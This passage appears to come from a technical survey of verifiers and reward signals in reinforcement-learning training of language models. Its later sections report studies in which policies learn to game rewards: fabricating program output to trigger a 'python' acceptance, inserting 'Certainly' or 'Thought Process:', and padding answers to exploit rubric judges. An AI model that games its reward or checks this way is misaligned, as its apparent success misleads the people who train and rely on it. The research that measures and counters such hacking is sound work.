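Nie and colleagues had first tested the validators on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known answers. About 13% of the models' answers in their sample were correct. The main validator accepted 34% of the correct answers, and 31% of the answers it accepted were correct, which implies that it also accepted about 11% of the wrong ones. If it accepted right and wrong answers at those same rates in a set where only about 4% of answers were correct, only 11% of the answers it accepted would be correct. The validator may therefore have worked no worse on the unsolved questions than on the exam, but had fewer correct answers to find because the questions were harder.

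When a model answers more questions correctly, a larger share of the answers a validator accepts will be correct, even if the validator is no better. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the exam with tools. If the old validator judged those answers with the same two error rates, about 90% of the answers it accepted would be correct.

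The exam results also show that accuracy can be misleading. The validator with the highest precision, a combination of two models, judged 85.4% of the answers correctly, but rejecting every answer would have scored about 87%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a plain prompt accepted 91% of the correct answers but, judging from the published figures, also accepted 89% of the wrong ones, a J of about 0.02. More rounds of checking didn't reliably help. Going from three rounds to five with OpenAI's o3 made the validator reject more correct answers and lowered the share of accepted answers that were correct from 31% to 26%.

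### Stronger tests and panels of judges

Expert labels are expensive, so a team may want to check a larger sample against a second, more careful verifier. For programs, this means a larger test suite. Gupta and Joshi report that an 80-fold expansion of the tests for HumanEval, a set of Python problems, reduced models' measured success by up to 19.3% to 28.9%. The original tests of a similar set, MBPP, accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that an extended suite rejected, but only about half of those programs were wrong on inspection. Somebody therefore has to read a sample of such disagreements before counting them as false positives. Similar static audits can also predict which tasks have weak tests that will reward wrong code during training.

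For prose, the usual substitute is a panel of judges that vote. A panel should be more reliable than any of its members if they make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine models from seven developers. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators chose.

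The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula given above for repeated responses, nine judges are then equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges, and five are equivalent to about 2.0. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the equivalent number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Choosing judges from different developers helped very little. The average correlation was 0.39 between judges from different developers and 0.44 between judges from the same developer, and the most closely correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike, which reduced the panel to 1.9 effective votes.

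When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Nor did the majority improve much on the best single judge, as these accuracy figures show:

| Task | Panel majority | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the more plausible explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
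| Choosing the better of two responses | 92.7% | 95.5% |

A team needs labelled examples to know which judge is best, and the 400 expert labels from the fourth test would help. In this study, using those labels to choose one good judge would have been better than paying for nine.

The sentence-pair tasks exaggerate the problem somewhat. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some shared errors may be defensible readings that most annotators did not choose. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and 2.0 on the choice between two responses, where the correct labels were fixed in advance. None of the tasks involved grading an answer against a reference or a rubric, and stronger judges are now available. A team can calculate how many votes its own panel is worth from a few hundred labelled cases.

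Panels are still useful for choosing which items experts should check. On the first set of sentence pairs, the majority was right 90.9% of the time when the judges were unanimous and 63.1% when at least one dissented. Experts who read only the disputed items would see about 90% of the majority's errors, but they would still have to read more than two-thirds of the items.

Correlated errors matter most when a panel is the reference for measuring another judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which a panel of frontier models checked a weaker judge's verdicts on rubric criteria. On medical rubrics, the weaker judge had a false positive rate of 10.3% and a false negative rate of 6.8%, which give a J of 0.83. On scientific rubrics, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%, which give a J of 0.76. These figures exclude every error that the judge shared with the panel. OpenAI's check of the HealthBench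 grader avoided this problem by using physicians as the reference, though only for 34 recurring criteria.

### What expert-labelled test sets have found

Several research groups have published sets of responses with expert labels. A team can use these sets to rule out a poor verifier before paying for its own labels.

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. An open reasoning model, QwQ-32B, answered them, and annotators trained in each field decided whether each response agreed with the reference answer. Verifiers' accuracy depended strongly on the subject. The most accurate specialised verifier, xVerify-9B-C, correctly judged 96% of the responses in chemistry, 94% in physics, 90% in biology and 83% in mathematics. A general model, Qwen3-14B, did about as well overall when it could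 read the full response and reason at length. When the researchers limited verdicts to eight tokens, models that reason before answering returned no valid verdicts. The first test would have found this failure.

Li and colleagues conclude that specialised verifiers are strict and general models lenient, but some of the figures behind this conclusion look unreliable. Qwen2.5-7B has the same accuracy in physics, 86.66%, in two settings that differ only in how long the verdict can be, yet it accepts 98% of correct answers in one and 87% in the other. Its chemistry results show the same discrepancy. The accuracy figures are more consistent, but they are a poor guide to which verifier to use now because they cover only open models from 2025 or earlier.

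A verifier can also reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FindTheFlaws*, using correct solutions and flawed ones in which experts had marked the errors. Models had to classify each solution as correct or flawed, then identify any error. The table gives the best model's result on each part. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of correct solutions a model recognised as correct with the share of its "correct" verdicts that were right.

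| Material | Recognising correct solutions (F1) | Flaws that the best model named | Flaws that experts named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 0.80 | 69% | not tested |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Flawed arguments that reach the right conclusion about a program | not tested | 40% | 26% |

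The last row matters most for rewarding sound reasoning. When a flawed argument reached the right conclusion, the best model usually failed to say what was wrong with it. So did the experts, which suggests that some of the marked flaws were open to dispute. The 34% for medicine comes from one clinician, whom the study compared with the combined view of several, so it doesn't show that models understand medicine better than doctors do.

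Having a correct solution for comparison helped. On the science questions, o3 located the first error in 79% of flawed solutions when it also had the correct one, compared with 69% for the best model without it. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-6 Astra now answers nearly all of the underlying GPQA Diamond questions correctly and would probably find more of the planted flaws.

Newer models still miss a wrong principle behind a right answer. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) uses 150 templates to generate engineering problems with complete worked solutions, so a program has every intermediate value. Three experts labelled 300 responses step by step. The program's check of the final answer matched their verdict 93.0% of the time, although the researchers had tuned the check on some of the same responses. But when the final answer was correct, the arithmetic check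 and an AI judge together found only 36% of the flawed steps the experts had marked.

The team then planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct answers. Rule-based checks flagged none of them, and none of the four AI judges flagged more than about a third. Human experts did far better on a related task. The team mixed faulty templates in with the real ones, and the experts rejected the faulty ones in all 60 readings. A majority of experts also rejected 15 of the 147 real templates that a panel of three AI judges had passed. These experts, unlike the specialists who missed many of the planted claims in *DeepFact*, had to solve a problem from each template by hand before seeing its solution, which may explain much of the difference between the two groups.

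Proofs are even harder to check, because a single bad step can be anywhere in many pages. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, had a language model rewrite each proof as a series of short modules. Each module stated its premises and conclusion in ordinary language and gave the argument connecting them. The model then checked each module separately, assuming the earlier results that module relied on were correct, and a final step decided which of the reported errors mattered.

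In one example, a proof established that a set never contains both a number and its negative, but later used this as if all the set's nonzero members had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The two statements may be pages apart in a long proof, but the module for the later step contains both, which makes the mismatch easier to see.

To test the method, the team used the referee reports from First Proof's second batch to build a set of 16 proofs with 24 errors. GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors when it read each proof whole and 66% when it used the modules. Of the errors it reported, 76% were real without the modules and 77% with them. The modules helped it find only about three more errors, a difference that chance could explain. Only three of the proofs were correct, too few to show how often the method would reject a correct proof. The team had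 also left out every solution on which the referees disagreed, which probably made the set easier than a typical batch.

For a larger test, the team collected 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later corrected. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the modular method again found more of the errors than reading the whole paper did, but it still missed roughly 40% of them after eight runs. A verifier like this could help a referee, but using it as the only reward in training would reinforce many flawed proofs.

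### From a fixed test set to a training run

All five tests measure a verifier on a fixed set of responses. Training changes the policy, so the verifier soon has to judge responses it wasn't tested on. Gupta and Joshi conclude that accuracy on a fixed set only roughly predicts whether training will improve or worsen the policy. In one study they cite, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Those figures come from one benchmark and don't provide a general threshold.

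Other results in the survey match the ranking of verifiers even less closely. The specialised verifier xVerify classified answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, but using it as the reward improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. A judge with a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark, yet it trained better policies. One reward model withstood a deliberate attack before training, but a policy still learned to exploit it. Testing before training can rule out a bad verifier, but it doesn't guarantee that training will go well with a verifier that passes.

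In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi proposed a list of what every study of this kind of training should report:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Its name, version and answer-extraction settings, the share of responses it can handle, what unit it judges, and its output limit. Name the grader for the final evaluation separately. |
| Verifier errors | False positive and false negative rates, or J with a margin of error, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Say whether the errors follow a pattern, test the two kinds separately, try to fool any judge, and count invalid responses. |
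| Training | A trusted measure of correctness beside the reward, results for the final and the best version of the policy, success in one attempt and in several, and the variation between runs. Don't treat the variety of the policy's outputs as a sign of health. |
| Evaluation | Results for more than one family of models, comparisons with random and format-only rewards, benchmarks newer than the model, a check for leaked questions, and a breakdown by problem and category. |
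| Rewards without reference answers | How often the reward itself is right, as well as how often the policy's self-generated labels are. |
| Data and release | An audit of the reference answers, a filter for true correctness on any examples copied from another model, and the published verdicts and code. |

A team can complete the first row and half of the second before training starts. It should also record how often the policy answers the training prompts correctly, which the list omits. Measuring the error rates at the end of training requires a second round of expert labels, on responses from the trained policy. The team should budget for this round when it plans the first.

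## What a verifier's errors do to the trained model

How good a verifier has to be depends on the kind of errors it makes. If the errors are random, a policy can still improve when the verifier's J is as low as 0.3, though more slowly. If the policy can learn to produce a false positive at will, training can fail even when the verifier makes few errors at the start.

### When errors are random

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and on nothing else about the response. Suppose the verifier accepts a share a of wrong responses and rejects a share b of correct ones. If a share c of the policy's responses is correct, the average reward is

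R = c(1 − b) + (1 − c)a = a + (1 − a − b)c = a + Jc

With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, J is 0.7 and the average reward is 0.2 + 0.7c. If the policy goes from 50% correct to 60%, its average reward rises by 0.07, from 0.55 to 0.62. With a perfect verifier, it would rise by 0.10. The constant 0.2 has no effect on training because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward.

When the verifier's errors are random, making wrong answers more persuasive doesn't help, and the policy can raise its average reward only by being right more often.

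Rad and colleagues work out what this does to GRPO. In a large group, the average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ = √(R(1 − R)) is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is the share of wrong responses to a prompt, it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η depends on the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is positive, wrong responses become rarer. If J is zero, there is no systematic change, and if J is negative, wrong responses take over. When the policy never answers a prompt correctly, p is 1 and the rate is zero, so even a perfect verifier can't teach it anything from that prompt.

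As long as J is positive, the equation leads to the same end point as it would with a perfect verifier, but takes more steps. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. The delay is longer on hard prompts, because random false positives also increase σ. With J at 0.7, the gap between correct and wrong responses is 70% of its value with a perfect verifier when the policy is right half the time. At the same J, when the policy is right one time in twenty, the gap is 36% of that value in large groups, or about 58% in groups of eight.

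### The coding experiments

Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran each program against its tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. They trained for 1,410 steps in each run and repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

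| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

As predicted, the model improved when J was above 0 and got worse when J was below 0. With J at 0.7, it gained 5.8 points instead of 8.0. The runs were too short to show whether models trained with noisy verifiers would eventually have caught up.

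The collapse at −0.1 is surprisingly severe. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model wrote longer responses, which the training software cut off and scored as zero, lowering the true J further. A team should therefore be wary of a measured J just above zero. With the 0.07 margin of error in the example with 400 expert labels, the true J could be negative when the measured J is 0.05.

Of the two settings with J at 0.3, the one with only false positives did worse than the one with only false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to their long-run learning rates, but those rates predict faster progress late in training when there are no false negatives. The formula for the gap offers a better explanation. If the policy solved every problem 12.8% of the time, J/σ would be 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. In groups of eight, the gap is still larger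 with only false negatives, but only by about a quarter. The order reverses once the policy is right most of the time. Random false positives therefore do more harm than random false negatives on hard prompts, and less on easy ones.

Errors that slow training can also permanently lower the model's accuracy. Rad and colleagues ran their experiments without the usual penalty for drift from the original model. With the penalty, their equations predict that training settles where the push from the reward balances the pull back towards the original model, and that a lower J leads to a lower final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments with such a penalty and a fixed training length, in which random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs also lacked the usual limit on the size of each update, which may explain part of the loss.

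### Errors the policy can trigger

Many verifier errors depend on something in the response, such as a phrase or a format. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call these systematic errors. They built several into a verifier to see how each would affect training. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, so the researchers always knew the right answer. They trained two models for 500 steps, and the table gives each model's accuracy on new problems.

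| Error built into the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
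| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With the "python" error, Qwen3-1.7B ended at 0.6% accuracy, below the 20.6% it started from and the 85.6% it reached with a clean verifier. It learned to write a Python program and make up the output instead of doing the arithmetic. With the "Certainly" error, it put the word at the front of its responses and then mostly reasoned correctly. Its accuracy stopped rising once nearly every response earned the reward, because the responses in a group then all had an advantage of zero. The same thing happened when the verifier accepted near misses.

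Egashira and colleagues wanted to find out what separates a stall from a collapse, so they measured a phrase's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage a perfect verifier would give to responses containing the phrase. A positive value means the phrase tends to appear in correct responses. They then trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger.

"To the result" appeared in 12% of responses at the start and had a conditional advantage of 0.27. The model trained on it ended with about 68% of its answers correct. "Reason step by" was about as common, but its conditional advantage was −0.13, and the model trained on it ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering, with 2% correct. "Let me verify" had a similarly negative conditional advantage but appeared in only 6% of responses. The model trained on it never started using the phrase and ended at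 89% correct. Common phrases associated with poor responses are therefore the most dangerous, although each phrase was tested in only one run.

J at the start of training doesn't predict these outcomes. In another experiment, the verifier accepted near misses only above the right answer or only below it. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, so J was higher at the start, but the trained models did worse. One likely reason is that the one-sided error pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

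The effect of a verifier's error also depends on the starting policy. An instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, so the error had no effect on it. The main results held for OLMo3-32B, which suggests that larger size alone does not protect a model.

An error that doesn't happen every time is harder to exploit. When "python" triggered acceptance 80% of the time, training slowed down a lot but did not fully collapse. At 50%, neither model exploited the error, and training went almost as well as with a clean verifier. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low, but that can't be the reason, because conditional advantage is measured with a perfect verifier's verdicts and doesn't change with how often the error occurs. A simpler explanation is that a correct answer always received the reward, while a wrong answer with the trigger received it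 only half the time. This result covers one trigger on one easy task, so it doesn't show that every error that occurs half the time is safe. On a prompt where the policy is almost never right, a trigger that works half the time could still be its best source of reward.

Systematic false negatives did much less damage, because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repeated English words that confused the language detector. After a delay, both improved at arithmetic. If the verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the policy can't avoid the error and learns nothing in that subject.

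Policies also find triggers that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a run against an AI judge in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another study they cite, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted.

### Training on tests with real gaps

Test suites written by people also accept wrong programs, though not because of a single trigger word. Rajan's audit found many such gaps but did not test how they affect a model trained with those suites. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, after preregistering the main comparisons and how large a loss would count as important.

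The experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained one group of models on the original tests and another on the extra tests. Both groups used the same 250 problems, random seeds and number of steps. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, with five runs of 400 steps in each group. Zhang then repeated the experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

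Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests. But on 292 problems the models hadn't trained on, models trained on the extra tests did only 0.20 points better. The upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5 points Zhang had set as the largest acceptable loss. The study therefore found no clear harm to the model's performance after training, even though the original tests had inflated its reward.

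The bound is less reassuring when compared with the total improvement. Both groups gained only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 on a second benchmark, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a large part of the gain. Gains this small also limit how much a bad reward could reduce them.

#### What the extra reward paid for

Zhang examined all 2,821 responses from the main model that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. Under written rules that a person had approved, 47.6% were truly wrong, with a margin of error from 36.4% to 60.5%. In most of the others, the extra tests were at fault because they rejected correct code or used inputs that the problem didn't allow. Counting every disagreement between the two test suites as a bug would therefore have given roughly twice the true number of wrong programs. The share of truly wrong responses was 45.4% for the DeepSeek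 model and 62.8% for the Llama model, though Zhang checked the Llama responses least thoroughly.

Training did reinforce some of these programs. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every passing program failed the extra ones, so these programs received all of the positive advantage. But the share of rewarded responses that were false positives barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last, a difference that chance could explain. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the models were already making and did not teach them to exploit the tests.

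The contrast with the "python" error suggests why. A policy can use the same word on every problem, but a program that passes three weak tests on one problem usually doesn't help on the next. On the problem that produced the most persistent false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the policy hadn't settled on one wrong solution even there.

#### Predicting where the errors will fall

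Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model, only 4,000 for all 250 problems, and ran each against both sets of tests. A problem's leakiness was the share of programs that failed the extra tests among those that passed the original ones. Leakiness predicted well where training would reward false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80, or 0.79 after controlling for difficulty. The correlation was 0.81 for the DeepSeek model and 0.70 for the Llama model. On problems the audit had flagged, 45.9% of the main model's rewarded responses were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

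Repairing the tests for 18 problems would remove about half of the errors. A clean result on a single problem is less reliable, because some problems had only a few passing programs to check. Training later exposed false positives on 74 problems that the audit had passed.

The audit needs a second, stricter verifier. If that verifier is easy to run, a team can train on it directly, as Zhang's second group did. The audit is more useful when the stricter check is slow or needs an expert. A team could then apply the check to a few accepted responses per prompt and repair the prompts where it finds the most errors.

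#### How far the result extends

All three models were small, the problems were short, and the main runs lasted 400 steps. Zhang also ran the two repeat models for 800 steps and found no increase in false positives, but only the DeepSeek runs were precise enough to rule out a modest one. A stronger model might detect weak tests and learn a trick that passes many of them. Longer tasks also give a model more ways to pass without solving them.

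The average may also hide some damage. On new problems whose original tests were leaky, the main model scored 1.6 points lower after training on the original tests, but the DeepSeek model scored 1.4 points higher. Zhang had not planned this comparison, and the conflicting results don't settle the question.

### Why some studies call noise harmless and others destructive

Two papers have titles that seem to contradict each other. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of responses. At reversal rates up to 20%, the final score stayed within one point of the score from clean training, and at 30% it was about two points lower. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found losses of 8.5 to 10 points on mathematics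 when every reference answer was wrong, and measurable losses even when 10% were wrong.

The two studies used different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues reversed verdicts at random, drawing new reversals each time the policy saw a problem. Reversing every verdict in a group flips the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens 20% of the time, the average advantage over many steps keeps its correct sign and 60% of its clean value (80% − 20%).

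A wrong reference answer is the same every time, so J on that question is negative for as long as the reference stays in the training set. Zhu and Kang took their wrong references from the model's own mistakes, which made them especially easy for the model to match. Its average reward was 149% higher on the wrong references than on correct ones, because training mostly rewarded it for repeating errors it already tended to make. When every reference was wrong, the model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

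An average J can hide this problem. Suppose a checker makes no mistakes of its own, but 10% of the reference answers are wrong, and on those questions it accepts 20% of the policy's wrong answers. J is 1 on the questions with correct references and −0.2 on the rest, for an average of 0.88. This looks excellent, but the policy is learning the wrong answer on one question in ten. A team should look for groups of prompts where J is low or negative, and check the references where the policy often gives the same answer but that answer doesn't match the reference.

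Wrong references do similar damage in real datasets. Zhu and Kang checked 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating ordinary questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original questions gave accuracy 5.7% to 12.1% lower than training on the corrected ones. A method that adjusts the training signal for known error rates didn't reliably help, even in the mathematics experiments, where they gave it the true rates. The method assumes random errors, so it can't identify which questions have a bad answer.

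The reassuring study, by Plesner and colleagues, used only 90 validation problems, and at 20% reversals its margin of error allows a loss of up to 2.9 points. Other papers cite this study for a safe level of 15%, but its current version says that it establishes no general threshold and doesn't cover persistent biases. Even random errors did more harm when they affected individual responses than when they affected whole groups. Reversing 10% of individual responses lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing 10% of whole groups lowered it only to 0.891, although both settings have a J of 0.8.

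Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with AI judges that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after only 39 steps and then fell, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. They did only one training run with each judge and didn't identify the cause, but this pattern is expected when a policy finds errors it can exploit.

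### Random rewards that appear to work

If J is zero, random-error theory predicts no systematic improvement. But when Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random in 2025, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and that Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

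Shao's team proposed that the limit on each update favours responses the model is already likely to produce. Qwen often solves mathematics problems by writing code, so training with random rewards could strengthen that useful habit.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama. On a benchmark that couldn't have been in that data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also finds signs of memorisation in the internal activity of Qwen models, but not in that of Llama or OLMo.

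*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts, arguing that the effect of the update limit is too small and that its own training data was not contaminated. It proposes that a stronger model suffers less damage because it writes fewer wrong responses that random rewards could reinforce by accident.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested whether the effect of random rewards depends on the model. They trained two versions of OLMo-2 on identical responses with identical random rewards. One version came from the end of general pre-training, and the other from slightly later, after some training on more specialised material. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Because the problems were new, memorised test answers can't easily explain the gains. Response quality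 can't explain the difference between the versions, since both trained on the same responses. Mao and colleagues conclude that the later version already had abilities it wasn't fully using.

In one setting, the later version went from 13.5% to 80% in its best run, but the average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points. Picking the best run requires knowing the right answers, which the random rewards didn't provide.

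These explanations can all be partly true, and the dispute remains open. A policy's score can rise even if the verifier's verdicts contain no information, so a team testing a verifier gets a fairer comparison from a second run with random rewards. In the original Qwen experiment, correct rewards raised the score only 7.7 points more than random rewards did.

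## Watching a training run and repairing the reward

Reward rises in almost every training run because training optimizes the policy to increase it. The responses may be getting better, or the policy may be learning to exploit the verifier, and often both happen at once. In arithmetic, researchers can check whether responses are improving by comparing them with the right answers, but a team that trains on rubrics usually can't, so it needs a second measure of quality that isn't part of the reward.

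In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the same responses on the same rubrics, but the researchers never used its scores in the reward.

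A rubric reward can fail because the judge misapplies the rubric and credits a response for something it doesn't do. It can also fail because the rubric omits something that matters, even when the judge applies it correctly. Using a better judge reduces the first kind of failure but not the second.

### When the judge misapplies the rubric

To measure judge errors during a run, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at what the policy had just learned to get credit for. Every 25 steps, the training judge scored the policy's responses to the same 300 test prompts. A criterion was newly credited if the judge marked it as met at that checkpoint but not at the one before. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that every member of the panel rejects:

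exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

Suppose the judge newly credits criteria worth 50 points, and all three panel members reject criteria worth 20 of those points. The exploitation rate is then 20/50, or 40%.

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The judge's own scores climbed throughout, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. With the strong judge, the two sets of scores moved together, and the exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger policies didn't help. For policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, the rate under the weak medical judge again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

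The rate can also rise when the policy hasn't learned a new way to fool the judge. A judge's verdicts vary somewhat between checkpoints, so some new credits are wrong by chance. If real improvement slows, these errors make up a larger share of the new credits. A team should therefore plot the number of wrong credits as well as their share. In the weak-judge runs, the widening gap between the judge's total score and the panel's is stronger evidence of hacking than the rate alone.

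HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. The policy trained with the weak medical judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The published checkpoint scores show that it lost about a fifth of its gain, although the paper reports a quarter. This policy had exploited the weak judge but still scored above the original model. The policy trained with the strong judge peaked at 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

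The panel can be wrong too. On responses graded by medical and science experts, its members had F1 scores of 79 to 81 out of 100, averaged over met and unmet criteria. The strong training judge scored 80 and the weak one 75 or 76. Since the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel did, some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been correct. The rise under the weak judge is harder to explain by panel error, because the same panel applied the same instructions at every checkpoint.

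The study also shows that the figures Gupta and Joshi cite for the weak judge can give a misleading impression of J. In medicine, they cite 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. Together with the judge's 82.9% agreement with the panel, these add up to 100%, so they are shares of all criteria, not the error rates needed to calculate J. Subtracting them from 1 gives 0.83, which is too high. If the panel judged 30% of the criteria to be met, J would be about 0.63 in medicine and 0.57 in science.

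#### Three recurring mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 wrong credits, then sorted the explanations into three types. The examples in this table are invented and use the phenytoin question, in which low albumin makes an adequate drug level look too low.

| Judge's mistake | Share of wrong credits | Criterion | What the response says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Advises keeping the current dose and measuring the free level | Recommends measuring the free level but gives no advice on the dose |
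| Credits what the response never said | 34.6% | Warns that a higher dose could be toxic | Recommends caution with phenytoin |
| Matches the topic and not the claim | 29.4% | States that the low albumin makes the total level misleading | Mentions that phenytoin binds to albumin |

This mix barely changed during training and was almost the same for both judges, though the weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits. Splitting criteria that list separate requirements can prevent some of these mistakes. Asking the judge about one criterion at a time may not help much, since it changed agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 points on the expert-graded medical responses.

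### When the rubric leaves out what matters

The medical policy trained with the strong judge had few misapplied criteria, so it provides a good test of the rubrics themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare its responses with the original model's on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original on 78.4%. The rubric-free judges also rated each response from 1 to 7:

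| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model covered more ground, but its responses were nearly three times as long and contained more mistakes. The rubrics encouraged this, because 90.2% of the weight across 12,956 criteria rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on the absence of errors or other faults. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to any response without getting the medicine right.

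The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reprints one of its medical rubrics, for a question that is only about the typical age range of children with nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One of the 16 criteria requires a brief, direct answer, but others require a separate section on the upper age limit, a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". A judge that applied this rubric perfectly would still reward an essay in reply to a question that needs one sentence.

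Longer responses had more wrong claims mostly because they had more claims. When the policy met more presence criteria on a prompt, the number of incorrect claims tended to rise, but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed. This is only a correlation. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the policy with more weight on faults, which would have tested whether the imbalance caused the decline.

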